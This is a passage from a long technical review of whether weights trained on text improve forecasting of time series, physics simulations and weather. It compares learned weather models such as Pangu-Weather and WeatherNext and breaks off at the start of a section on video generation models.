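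They built two systems around the full GPT-2. One kept GPT-2 frozen and fed it patches expressed as mixtures of word vectors, and the other trained all of it. They made three versions of each system: one with text-trained weights, one with random weights and one with no language model. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE) for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Frozen: text | Frozen: random | Frozen design: no model | Trained: text | Trained: random | Trained design: no model |
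|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer readings, every 15 minutes | 0.353 | 0.382 | 0.328 | 0.354 | 0.340 | 0.351 |
| Weather | 0.225 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.261 |
| Wind (unseen) | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 | 0.963 | 1.324 | 1.564 |
| Solar (unseen) | 0.228 | 0.293 | 0.287 | 0.274 | 0.297 | 0.311 |

In the frozen system, text-trained weights had a lower MSE than random ones on all 17 test sets. However, a frozen random network is a weak baseline, and this one did worse than having no language model on 15 of the 17.

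The version without a language model is the harder test. The frozen text-trained system beat it on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven unseen ones. Letting the random network learn also makes the comparison fairer. In that comparison, starting from text-trained weights gave better results on seven of the ten familiar datasets and five of the seven unseen ones. These results are much less one-sided, but they still favour text training, especially on the unseen datasets.

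These results also agree with Tan and colleagues more than the tone of the dispute suggests. The frozen language model did worse than no language model on four familiar datasets: two sets of electrical transformer readings, road traffic and electricity use. The earlier study included all four of these but none of the unseen datasets.

Researchers usually rescale these benchmarks so that each series has a variance of 1, in which case always forecasting the average gives an MSE of about 1. If the wind data were rescaled this way, the text-trained systems did roughly as well as always forecasting the average, and the others did much worse. In that case, the gain on wind shows that the text-trained systems avoided bad forecasts on unfamiliar data, which is useful, but not that they could predict the wind.

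Written prompts also confound the comparison between text-trained and random weights. Each series comes with a prompt that names the dataset, describes its background and lists statistics of the recent values. A text-trained network can already read this, while a random one would have to learn to from the forecasting data. Accuracy fell noticeably when Qiu and colleagues removed the prompts, most of all on unseen datasets. Some of the advantage may therefore come from reading the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show how well the same weights handle measurements alone.

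The benefit was greatest for series whose typical values drift over time, in real data and in artificial series with controlled drift. To see when the system relied on GPT-2, Qiu and colleagues trained a router that sent each patch either through the language model or around it. On the unseen datasets, the router sent 65–84% of patches through the frozen text-trained model but only 14–26% through one with random weights. On electricity use, where the language model didn't help, the router sent 14% of patches through it even with text-trained weights. Replacing GPT-2 with the much newer Qwen3 didn't consistently improve the results.

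### Faster learning or better forecasts

Starting from text-trained weights might help a network learn faster, or make its final forecasts better. A comparison made partway through training can't distinguish the two. Roger and colleagues tracked Qwen3-0.6B throughout training on binned values from 152 collections of time series, and compared it with the same network started from random weights.

Some of their runs used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way of adjusting a large network. Instead of changing a weight matrix W, LoRA leaves it frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

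x′ = (W + α × B × A) x

where α is a fixed scale. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, changing it directly means training a million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, LoRA trains only 16,000. The number 8 is called the rank, and a low rank limits LoRA to simple changes.

Roger and colleagues measured how many times more steps a fully trained random network needed to reach the same forecasting score.

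| Part of the text-trained model that they trained | Saving in training steps |
|---|---|
| Everything | 6.8-fold |
| LoRA in the attention layers | 5.2-fold |
| LoRA in the attention layers, plus input and output layers | 3.4-fold |
| Input and output layers only | 2.3-fold |

A 6.8-fold saving means that if the random network needs 1,000 steps, the text-trained one needs about 150.

Early in training, text-trained weights can make a large difference. After 128 training steps, the text-trained model with LoRA in its attention layers had an error score of 20 for one-step forecasts, while the same model started from random weights had 155. The score averages the quantile penalty described earlier, so lower is better. Both were still worse than ARIMA, a classical statistical method, which scored 12. For 64-step forecasts at this stage, the text-trained start was ahead when all the weights were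 trainable (119 against 169), and level with the random start in the two set-ups that trained the input and output layers but not the whole backbone.

By step 4,096, networks from both starts had reached similar errors in every set-up. They also represented simple test waves similarly, scoring between 0.86 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means that two networks represent the same similarities and differences between inputs. In this experiment, starting from text-trained weights shortened training but had little effect on the final errors or representations.

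How much this head start helps depends on the amount of data. With half a million training windows, as here, one can train the random network for longer. With a few hundred measurements, the random network would soon start memorising them, so the head start could become a lasting advantage. The direct evidence for this is mixed. Pretraining on text helped on the pixel task of Rothermel and colleagues, which had 40,000 training images, but it did not help Tan and colleagues when they cut their data to a tenth.

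### Maps of the early universe

Heneka and colleagues ran the clearest physics experiment, using simulated maps of the 21-centimetre signal, the radio signal from hydrogen in the early universe. They compared Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model trained only on text, with the same model with random weights and with ordinary networks.

In the first task, Heneka and colleagues froze the backbone and trained the connectors to infer the six properties of the simulated universe. They reduced each map to 47 numbers by averaging over the sky and over blocks of 50 time slices. They trained on 3,800 maps and kept the connectors to single linear layers so that the connectors could not solve the problem by themselves.

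The network with a million weights, trained from scratch, had the lowest loss, followed by the text-trained backbone, the random backbone, and the network with 32,000 weights, also trained from scratch. Text-trained weights therefore helped, but the million-weight network did better with less than a three-hundredth of the backbone's weights. The two networks trained from scratch made 40,000 passes through the data, while the backbones made 1,500.

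Two details suggest how the backbone helped. Adding untrained layers to a random backbone improved the results. Heneka and colleagues think that a deeper random network mixes the inputs in more varied ways, which gives the output connector more combinations to use. The text-trained backbone also did better when they wrapped the 47 numbers in the markers of a chat conversation, such as "user" and "assistant". These markers carry no information about the universe, but the model had processed them constantly during its training, and they may have helped it process the new number vectors by placing them among familiar ones. The markers had little effect when the backbone's weights were random.

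In the second task, the network generated the maps patch by patch, predicting each patch from the ones before it. This is much closer to forecasting a physical field. Heneka and colleagues trained different amounts of the network, always for 20 passes through the data, and compared the results with smaller networks trained from scratch. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting the next patch.

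| Weights trained | Text-trained backbone | Random backbone | Ordinary network with as many trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million (everything) | 0.0839 | 0.0871 | same as random backbone |
| 5.5 million (LoRA, rank 8) | 0.0875 | 0.098 | 0.0951 |
| 2.2 million (LoRA, rank 2) | 0.0930 | 0.2232 | 0.1039 |
| 1.0 million (frozen backbone) | 0.099 | 0.2186 | 0.116 |

The text-trained backbone did best in every row. With the backbone frozen or almost frozen, its error was less than half that of the random one. The random network with rank-2 LoRA produced patches that looked typical of the signal but could not predict how the large structures would develop. The text-trained network could predict this even with its backbone unchanged since text training.

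When the whole network was trained, starting from text-trained weights reduced the error by only 4% compared with starting from random ones. That difference is much larger than the variation between runs, but every run stopped after 20 passes, and the randomly initialized network might have closed the gap with more training, as it did for Roger and colleagues. Training all 360 million weights from scratch gave an error of 0.0871, which is lower than the error with the frozen text-trained backbone and matches the error when rank-8 LoRA was added to that backbone.

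Heneka and colleagues claim an advantage "for a given number of training iterations" and leave open whether that advantage justifies using a language model. They also did not tune the ordinary networks extensively, so a specialized network might do better with the same number of weights.

### Equations and moving particles

Other studies have applied text-trained weights to physical dynamics, but with weaker controls. In *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older text-trained model, on five equations in one spatial dimension. They first trained the input connector so that RoBERTa would keep its knowledge of language during fine-tuning. The idea is that the connector that disturbs this knowledge least also reuses it most. The table compares RoBERTa's errors (RMSE divided by the typical size of the solution)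 with those of a Fourier neural operator, a network designed for such equations.

| Equation | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Fourier neural operator |
|---|---|---|
| Advection | 0.0088 | 0.011 |
| Burgers | 0.0114 | 0.0031 |
| Diffusion–reaction | 0.0028 | 0.0014 |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |
| Navier–Stokes | 0.054 | 0.068 |

RoBERTa was more accurate on three of the five, but we can't tell whether its training on text helped without comparing it to a version that started from random weights.

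Another result from Ma and colleagues shows that comparing a pretrained network only with the same network trained from scratch can make pretraining look more useful than it is. On a problem about fluid seeping through porous ground, a network pretrained on images had an error of 0.0073 after fine-tuning, against 0.080 when trained from scratch. This elevenfold difference arose because the large general-purpose network was hard to train from scratch. A network that specialists had designed for the problem reached 0.0080 without pretraining.

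A more recent system combines a language model with a model of continuous change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMODE*, designed it for measurements that arrive at irregular times, with some objects or sensors missing. For each object it keeps a hidden state h that follows a learned differential equation,

dh/dt = f(h)

A solver moves h forward between measurements, and each new measurement corrects it. The resulting path has about 120 states, which an attention step compresses into a few vectors, with extra weight on moments of rapid change. Two added modules feed these vectors into a frozen language model, Vicuna-7B, along with a summary of the data's statistics. Each module multiplies its contribution by tanh(g), where g is a trained number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the modules contribute nothing at first, and training adjusts how much they add.

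Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two simulations, of particles joined by springs and of charged particles. For horizontal positions, its mean squared error was 0.0191 on the springs and 0.0483 on the charges, compared with 0.0237 and 0.0504 for the best competitor in each simulation. On the springs, that competitor was a graph network with no language model, and it beat the three other forecasters that had one. One of those three, OneFitsAll, is designed for measurements taken at regular intervals, and its error was 0.283, about twelve times the graph network's.

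So a frozen language model can be part of a good predictor of moving particles. It is less clear whether the language model helps, because the comparison in which it was replaced used New York taxi trips rather than particles. The table gives the mean squared errors from that comparison.

| Final predictor | Districts in the training data | Unseen districts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Vicuna-7B | 0.0062 | 0.0396 |
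| Six-layer transformer, trained from random weights | 0.0065 | 0.0521 |
| Small feed-forward network, trained from random weights | 0.0071 | 0.1048 |

The language model made little difference on familiar data and a larger difference on unseen data, as in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. The replacement transformer was far smaller than Vicuna, so its size could account for part of the gap. For the particles, most of the accuracy may come from the continuous-time encoder. When Zhang and colleagues swapped it for an encoder with fixed time steps, errors on the springs rose faster as more measurements went missing.

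### Why the weights help

One possible reason is that a 360-million-weight backbone can represent more complicated relationships than a small network can, whatever it learned first. Training the full-sized network from random weights tests this. In the map-generation task, an ordinary network of 5.5 million weights had an error of 0.0951, while the 360-million-weight network trained from random weights had an error of 0.0871, which is 8% lower. Starting from text-trained weights instead lowered the error by another 4%. Size therefore mattered more than text training in that comparison, though the smaller network was not carefully tuned.

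Another explanation is that text-trained weights are easier to adjust. Each training example moves the weights in some direction, called its gradient. If the directions conflict, a step that improves one forecast makes another worse. Roger and colleagues compared the gradients of 32 different time series. The gradients pointed in similar directions from the first step in the text-trained network. In the random network, they were almost unrelated until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and its errors began to fall only then. This fits the finding that training on text first shortens later training without changing the final result.

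Roger and colleagues favour a third account, in which text contains repetition, trends and sudden changes, and a network that has learned to follow these in language can reuse the same machinery on measurements. Their main evidence comes from a linear probe, a single formula that turns the frozen model's internal vectors into one number per token. They trained it on 1,920 Wikipedia passages, turning each passage into a curve. Training pushed each curve to resemble some real time series from a bank of 10,000 and penalised curves for being too alike in their frequencies.

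The curves matched 686 different real series, a variety that the penalty encouraged. With random weights they matched only 54, and when the researchers fed random tokens to the text-trained model, 4. On average the mean squared difference between a curve and its best match was 0.67. For two series that each have mean 0 and variance 1,

mean squared difference = 2 × (1 − r)

where r is their correlation, so 0.67 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67. That is a moderate resemblance, and each curve had thousands of series to choose from. The comparison with random weights is more telling. Among the 54 best matches in each case, the correlation was about 0.82 with text-trained weights and 0.64 with random ones.

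They then used these curves to forecast the second half of real series. For each series, they searched 10,000 text-derived curves for the closest match to the first half and took that curve's second half as the prediction. The average squared error was 1.91, compared with 2.27 for repeating the last value. But the method was more accurate in only 37% of cases, and its better average came from large gains in those cases. It resembles context parroting, except that it copies from curves derived from Wikipedia text instead of from the series' own past. Any large set of wandering curves would sometimes contain a good match, so the test needed a comparison with curves that had nothing to do with language.

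The probe shows that the model's vectors can be made to trace realistic curves, but not that a fine-tuned forecaster uses them. The frozen runs on the hydrogen maps are better evidence of reuse. The two backbones were the same size and their weights stayed fixed, so neither capacity nor ease of adjustment can explain why the error was 0.099 with text training and 0.219 without it. Either the text-trained backbone already performed some operation that was useful for the maps, or its weights had more suitable magnitudes, which let the connectors around it learn properly.

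Shuffling the weights within each matrix of the text-trained network could separate these last two possibilities, because it keeps the weights' typical sizes but destroys whatever they encode. If the shuffled network learned as fast and forecast as well as the original, the benefit would come from well-scaled weights. If it did no better than a network with random weights, the original must be reusing something it had learned. The forecasting studies by Qiu and colleagues, Roger and colleagues, and Heneka and colleagues used ordinary random weights, which change both the sizes of the weights and what they encode.

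Even clear evidence of reuse wouldn't show that the useful part came from language. Showing that would require a comparison with a network of the same design pretrained on something else, such as music, computer-generated patterns or simulated physics. Lu and colleagues came closest to this with the network pretrained to recall strings of random bits. It scored within 0.2 percentage points of the text-trained network on handwritten digits, but did worse than one with random weights on protein folds.

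## Weather forecasting

In most of the experiments so far, weights trained on text gave modest gains that only careful controls could detect. The most accurate learned weather forecasters don't use such weights. They use all or part of the transformer's design and learn the rest from records of the atmosphere, which makes weather the strongest case of the design transferring to a physical system.

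### Training data from a physics-based model

A learned forecaster is trained on many examples of the atmosphere's state at one moment, paired with its state a few hours later. Raw observations can't supply these pairs, because thermometers, balloons and satellites measure only some quantities in some places. Weather centres fill the gaps by correcting a short forecast from a physics-based model with the latest observations, a process called data assimilation. The result, called an analysis, is a best estimate of the atmosphere on a complete grid. A reanalysis applies the same procedure to decades of old observations.

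Most learned forecasters train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It gives the state of the atmosphere every hour on a grid with points 0.25 degrees apart, which comes to 341,880 hourly states for 1979 to 2017 alone.

These forecasters still depend on physics-based models, which helped produce their training data and usually help produce the analysis from which each new forecast starts.

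### Pangu-Weather step by step

*Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described Pangu-Weather, a transformer from the Chinese company Huawei. Its input is the state of the atmosphere at a single time. Each grid point has five quantities (temperature, humidity, two components of the wind, and the height of the pressure surface) at 13 pressure levels, plus four quantities at the surface. The input therefore has 69 values at each of 1,038,240 points, or about 72 million in total.

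To turn these values into vectors, the encoder divides the upper atmosphere into blocks of two pressure levels by four by four grid points. A trained layer converts the 160 values in each block into a vector of 192 numbers, which is large enough to hold all the block's information. The encoder divides the surface separately. The whole atmosphere, including the surface, becomes 8 × 360 × 181 = 521,280 vectors.

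The processor, a stack of 16 transformer blocks, then exchanges information between the vectors. Pangu-Weather divides the atmosphere into windows of at most 144 vectors and applies attention only within each window. Each layer would need about 270 billion comparisons if every vector attended to every other, and the windows reduce that number about 3,600-fold. The windows shift by half their width from one layer to the next, so information can still spread across their boundaries. They also wrap around the globe, because the left and right edges of a world map are adjacent.

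Bi and colleagues made one more change to suit the Earth. They add a trained number b to each attention score:

score = q · k / √d + b

The value of b depends on latitude and height as well as on the positions of the two vectors within their window. Neighbouring patches are much further apart near the equator than near the poles, and b lets the network treat the two cases differently.

Finally, a decoder turns each vector back into a block of measurements. The output is a number for every quantity at every point, rather than tokens from a vocabulary. Training lowers the average absolute difference between these numbers and the ERA5 values, with different weights for different quantities.

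Longer forecasts use rollout. Most learned forecasters use a single network with a six-hour step, but Bi and colleagues trained four networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and always use the longest step that fits. A 56-hour forecast takes two 24-hour steps, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps. A ten-day forecast takes ten steps instead of forty, which gives errors fewer chances to build up. But forecasts for successive hours can come from different networks, so they may not fit together smoothly.

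In tests on 2018 weather data, the learned model Pangu-Weather beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast on every variable compared. One standard variable is the height at which the pressure is 500 hectopascals, roughly halfway up the atmosphere by mass. In five-day forecasts of this height, the root-mean-square error was about 30 metres for Pangu-Weather, 34 metres for the ECMWF forecast and 47 metres for FourCastNet, an earlier learned model. Pangu-Weather took 1.4 seconds on one graphics processor to produce a forecast, whereas the physics-based model needed hours on a supercomputer.

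The comparison somewhat favoured Pangu-Weather, because Pangu-Weather started from ERA5, which is not available in time for a live forecast, while the ECMWF model started from the analysis available on the day. Later models have run live, which removes this doubt.

### Meshes and waves instead of patches

A grid of latitudes and longitudes divides a sphere unevenly. Points 0.25 degrees apart in longitude are about 28 kilometres apart at the equator but only about half a kilometre at 89 degrees north, so a network on this grid uses much of its computation near the poles.

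GraphCast, Google DeepMind's 2023 model, avoids this with a graph neural network. Its encoder maps the grid values onto a mesh of points spread almost evenly over the globe. The processor repeatedly updates each mesh point with information from its connected points, and the decoder transfers the result back to the grid. GraphCast is not a transformer, but its rollout works the same way.

A spectral model such as SFNO, the spherical Fourier neural operator, describes each field as a sum of waves on a sphere, from planet-wide to short. It multiplies the waves by trained weights and converts the result back into a map. A single operation can therefore connect distant places, whereas a model that uses a mesh or windows passes information outward in stages.

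The designs have also merged. WeatherNext 3, Google's newest model, uses graph layers to move data between the grid and a mesh of 40,962 points, and a 32-layer transformer on the mesh. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's inputs and targets, all of which are weather data or simple facts such as the date, the elevation and the position of coastlines. *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes GEM-3, which stays on the latitude–longitude grid and limits each patch's attention to its neighbourhood. GEM-3 also uses several components common in recent language models, including rotary embeddings, which encode position.

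| Model | Main design | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Transformer with windows | ERA5 |
| GEM-3 | Transformer with local attention | ERA5 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | Transformer on a mesh | ERA5, ECMWF analyses, cyclone records |
| WeatherNext 3 | Transformer on a mesh | The same kinds of data, plus satellite images, rainfall estimates and station readings |
| GraphCast | Graph neural network | Reanalysis |
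| SFNO | Spectral network | Reanalysis |

None of these models learned from text. Like language models, the transformers among them use attention, are built from stacked blocks, and feed their predictions back in as input. GraphCast and SFNO succeeded without attention, so even that isn't essential to forecasting weather.

### Producing many possible forecasts

A network that minimises its average error tends to blur whatever is uncertain, such as a storm's track. Forecasters prefer an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible future.

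*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that generates an ensemble of forecasts by adding randomness to its network. At each six-hour step, the model draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into layers throughout the network. Each draw changes the whole calculation slightly, so repeated runs from the same starting state give different forecasts. The ensemble also combines results from four networks, each trained from different random weights, because any one network may have learned something wrong.

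During training, the model makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of each quantity at each point. With y for the true value, the penalty is

½ × (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ × |x₁ − x₂|

The penalty is zero if the true value lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise equals the distance from the true value to the nearer forecast. If the temperature is 20 degrees, forecasts of 22 and 26 receive a penalty of 2. The model can't avoid penalties by scattering its forecasts widely, because both would then often fall on the same side of the true value and far from it.

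The penalty is an estimate of the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which researchers also use to compare finished ensembles. A lower CRPS is better, and for a single forecast it equals the absolute error.

### Forecast skill in 2026

WeatherNext 3 makes 64 forecasts at a time, up to 15 days ahead. It uses two analyses six hours apart, plus hourly satellite images that are at least five hours more recent than the latest analysis. This lets it start a new forecast every hour instead of every six. It also learned directly from weather station measurements and can predict temperature at places between stations.

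Rasp and colleagues compared it with the previous version, WeatherNext 2, and with two ECMWF ensembles, the physics-based ENS and the learned AIFS ENS. Most of their tests covered 2024 and used a version of the model trained on data up to the end of 2023.

| What they tested | Compared with | Reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Upper atmosphere, 2024 | WeatherNext 2 | about 5% |
| Upper atmosphere, first week, July–August 2026 | AIFS ENS | about 10% |
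| Temperature at unseen stations, short range | WeatherNext 2 | up to 30% |
| Temperature at unseen stations, short range | ENS | up to 40% |
| Rainfall, satellite estimates, short range | WeatherNext 2 and ENS | up to 60% |
| Rainfall, US radar, short range | WeatherNext 2 and ENS | up to 30% |
| Rainfall, gauges, short range | WeatherNext 2 and ENS | up to 10% |

The 5% gain means that WeatherNext 3 can forecast about six hours further ahead than WeatherNext 2 with the same accuracy. It came out little more than a year after WeatherNext 2. Physics-based forecasting has traditionally gained about a day per decade, and at that rate a six-hour gain takes two and a half years.

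The rainfall results need more caution. The satellite estimates behind the 60% figure were also among the model's training targets, which gives it an advantage over ENS. The gains were smaller when measured against radar and rain gauges, which are independent checks. Part of the difference may arise because the gauge test used daily totals, while the satellite and radar tests used six-hour totals.

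Individual forecasts also contain flaws. Some rainfall maps have faint hexagons that follow the model's mesh, and predicted station temperatures can jump at the boundary between six-hour steps. Rasp and colleagues explain that the training penalty is calculated separately for each place and time, so the model can score well without making every map realistic as a whole. The median and other statistics taken over all 64 forecasts are mostly free of these flaws.

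### Tropical cyclones

Cyclone forecasts must predict both a storm's track and its intensity. Large-scale winds steer the storm, which favours global models, but its intensity depends partly on small-scale processes near its centre, so forecasters have relied on detailed regional models to predict it. Learned global models did well on tracks but persistently underestimated intensity, as *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) also notes. Analyses on a 28-kilometre grid smooth out the strongest winds, and a model trained only on these analyses learns to do the same.

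Alet and colleagues added records of the position, wind speed and size of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training data. These records take up about 10 megabytes, compared with about 20 terabytes of atmospheric data. The researchers drew each storm onto the global grid as extra fields for the model to predict. The model learned to infer a storm's true strength from the smoothed atmosphere around it.

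On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's average error in the five-day track was 230 kilometres, compared with 335 for GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, and 370 for ENS. At three days, its error in wind speed was 3.75 knots lower than that of HAFS, a US regional model built for hurricanes. Training on the cyclone records also improved its long-range tracks by the equivalent of about six hours.

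The model was also better at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Alet and colleagues scored these predictions as

hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

The best score rose from just under 0.3, for leading operational models, to 0.5. Even at 0.5, there are as many false alarms and misses combined as hits.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that WeatherNext Cyclones also helped the US National Hurricane Center predict in 2025 that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and strike Jamaica. The centre's forecasters normally average several models. When Alet and colleagues added WeatherNext Cyclones to a version of that average, track errors fell by 28% and intensity errors by 6%. At longer range, the existing average predicted intensity better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone, so the physics-based models still contributed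 information that it lacked.

### What limits larger weather models

Language models have improved predictably as developers increased their size, data and computation. Two 2026 studies looked for similar scaling laws in weather models.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five designs on ERA5 under the same conditions. The validation loss L, the average squared error on a year that the models hadn't trained on, fell as a power of the amount of data D that they had processed:

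L = α × D^(−β)

A larger β means that further training helps more. A tenfold increase in D divides the loss by 10^β.

| Model | Design | β | Loss divided by, for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Transformer with windows | 0.51 | 3.2 |
| AIFS | Transformer on a graph | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| Pangu-Weather | Transformer with windows | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| GraphCast | Graph neural network | 0.36 | 2.3 |
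| SFNO | Spectral network | 0.34 | 2.2 |

The three transformers improved most with more data. GraphCast was the most accurate for a given number of weights and had the lowest error on surface temperature, but its operations suit current chips poorly. It used about 1% of a graphics processor's peak speed, compared with 37% for Aurora. Part of the transformer's advantage in weather forecasting is therefore that it runs efficiently on hardware optimised for transformers.

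Yu and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, training on more data worked better than enlarging the model. They also found that networks with longer vectors performed better than networks with more layers. GraphCast and SFNO worked well with a single processing layer, which suggests that changes over six hours are close to linear, meaning roughly proportional to differences in the starting state.

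Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, reached partly different conclusions. They took one plain transformer with windows, removed most of the features designed for weather, and trained versions with 0.7 million to 457 million weights. For a computing budget C, the best model size and the best number of training samples grew as

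size ∝ C^0.584 and samples ∝ C^0.431

With ten times the computation, the best model is about 3.8 times larger and processes 2.7 times as many samples. In tests by Subramanian and colleagues, adding layers worked slightly better than lengthening the vectors. They suggest that their simpler architecture and larger computing budgets may explain their disagreement with Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues stopped training before their models had gone through the dataset once, at a sixtieth of the largest budget in Subramanian and colleagues' main experiments.

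A plain model with 204 million weights roughly matched GraphCast after about six hours of training on 32 graphics processors, whereas GraphCast had needed about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips. A weather model evidently doesn't need an elaborate design to reach that level.

Subramanian and colleagues then used their formulas to plan two larger models, with 385 million and 1.24 billion weights, but both fell short of the predicted accuracy. The larger one had gone through the training data about 14 times and had begun to overfit, meaning it fitted the training years more closely without forecasting new ones better. Stronger measures against overfitting narrowed the gap between its performance on training years and new ones, but it still fell short of the predicted accuracy.

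The most likely cause is a shortage of data. The atmosphere produces only 8,766 new hourly states a year, each closely resembling the one before, while developers of language models can draw on trillions of words. Pretrained weights might help most when data is this scarce, but neither study tried starting from weights trained on text.

### Language models applied to weather

GPTCast, which Gabriele Franch and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the weather model that most resembles a language model. It forecasts rainfall over the next few hours from radar images. One network compresses each image into tokens from a learned vocabulary of radar patterns. A GPT-style transformer then predicts the tokens of the images that follow, and repeated sampling produces an ensemble of possible forecasts. The researchers trained it on six years of radar images from northern Italy, and its ensembles were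 more accurate than those of a standard method that extrapolates the movement of the rain. It is another case of design transfer, because it learned both its vocabulary and its forecasting skill from radar.

ClimateLLM, from 2025, uses a language model as its backbone. A Fourier transform separates weather fields into broad and fine patterns, and the backbone then processes these patterns over time. ClimateLLM's global grid has only 32 × 64 points, spaced 5.625 degrees apart, so its scores are not comparable with those of models that predict detail 22 times finer in each direction.

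Removing the Fourier transform or the prompts shows what those parts contribute, but only a comparison with the same model using random weights could show whether training on text helped. This is still an open question for weather, because experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues gave mixed results on local weather readings.

Unmodified language models contain some information about climate. *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5 and other models on the average July temperature at places across the world's land surface. The best model had a root-mean-square error of about 3.5 °C against the ERA5 reanalysis. The models reproduced the broad pattern of warm and cold regions, but their errors were much larger in high mountains.

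Asking a language model for the usual temperature at a place and time of year tests its recall. The answer is a 30-year average, which doesn't depend on the current state of the atmosphere, so a model could get every average right and still be unable to predict whether tomorrow will be hotter than today. Weather forecasters use such averages as a minimum standard, because a forecast that is no better than the seasonal average has no skill. A language model can call a specialised model to get an actual forecast.

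### Record-breaking weather

A year contains few extreme events, so a model can have an excellent average score and still fail on these events, where accurate forecasts matter most. Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues tested models on heat, cold and wind that broke the records in the training data. ECMWF's physics-based forecast was consistently more accurate on these events than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, another learned model. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. The further an event exceeded the old record, the larger their errors.

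This is expected when a model forecasts conditions outside the range of its training data, and blurring makes the problem worse. Bi and colleagues had already found that Pangu-Weather underestimated extreme values, and that the underestimation grew with the length of the forecast.

The models in that comparison date from 2023, and each gives a single forecast. Alet and colleagues argue that training on probabilities and on cyclone records overcomes much of the weakness, and their results on rapid intensification support this. But a storm can intensify rapidly without breaking any record, and their training data included many storms that intensified rapidly. There is even less evidence for extreme rain, because Rasp and colleagues scored rainfall only at thresholds up to 4 millimetres in six hours and left heavier rain for later work.

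### The missing butterfly effect

The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny disturbances spread from small scales to larger ones until they change the weather. This butterfly effect limits useful forecasts to roughly two weeks, however good the observations are.

In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the butterfly effect. They made very small changes to the starting state and measured how fast the forecasts moved apart. The differences grew rapidly at first in a physics-based model, but not in Pangu-Weather. If the atmosphere behaved as Pangu-Weather does, ever better observations could extend forecasts without limit. *Missing the Butterfly*, from August 2026, also addresses this sensitivity to initial conditions.

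The defect does limited harm to everyday forecasts, because the errors in a real analysis are far larger than the disturbances in question. With starting errors of realistic size, Pangu-Weather behaved much more like a physics-based model. An ensemble can also get its spread from sources other than differences in the starting state. WeatherNext Cyclones starts every forecast from exactly the same state and uses random numbers and four networks to make the forecasts differ. The resulting spread matches the size of its track errors about as well as in ENS.

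The defect matters more when scientists use a learned model as a substitute for the atmosphere, for instance to estimate how much a new satellite would improve forecasts. That improvement depends on how small errors grow, and a model can predict next week's weather accurately without having learned how they grow.

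## Video generation

A generated video can look right even if the model behind it computes motion wrongly, just as Pangu-Weather can forecast the weather well without reproducing how small errors grow. Forecasters can check a weather model's numbers against instruments, whereas people usually judge videos by eye. Some developers nevertheless present video models as simulators of the physical world, including for driving. The design of these models comes from language models, and some also use captions, text encoders or weights trained on language.

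### Predicting video tokens

One way to generate video is to turn it into tokens and train a transformer to predict the next one. *VideoPoet* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google model that works this way. A separate network, the video tokenizer, converts each clip into tokens from a learned vocabulary of 262,144 visual patterns. A two-second clip of 17 frames, each 128 × 128 pixels, becomes 1,280 tokens. The first frame takes 256, one for each square of 8 × 8 pixels, and each following group of four frames takes another 256. This compresses the clip about 290-fold, from about 6.7 million bits to 23,040.

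The transformer generates the tokens in order, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. To make a longer video, the model takes the last second as input and predicts the next second, a process called a rollout. A sharper clip of 896 × 512 pixels would need 35,840 tokens, too many to generate one at a time, so other transformers add the detail by filling in many tokens at once.

The transformer can't recover anything the tokenizer discards. Gu and colleagues report that small objects and fine details are difficult, especially when they move a lot. This is a drawback for physics, where the object of interest may be a ball only a few pixels wide.

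VideoPoet takes its architecture and training method from language models. T5 XL, a frozen encoder trained on text, converts prompts into vectors. A connector adapts these vectors for the main transformer, which was trained on images, video and sound. The training data included a billion captioned images and 270 million videos, about 100 million of them with text.

### Removing noise from patches

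Diffusion, the more common method, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a video. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes how Sora uses it. One network compresses a video into a smaller grid of continuous numbers, and software cuts the grid into patches that each cover a small area over a short time. A transformer learns to recover clean patches from noisy ones. To make a new video, the transformer starts with patches of pure noise and cleans them all together over many steps.

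NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) gives a common form of the training procedure. For a clean value x₀ and random noise ε, the noisy value at noise level σ is

x = σ × ε + (1 − σ) × x₀

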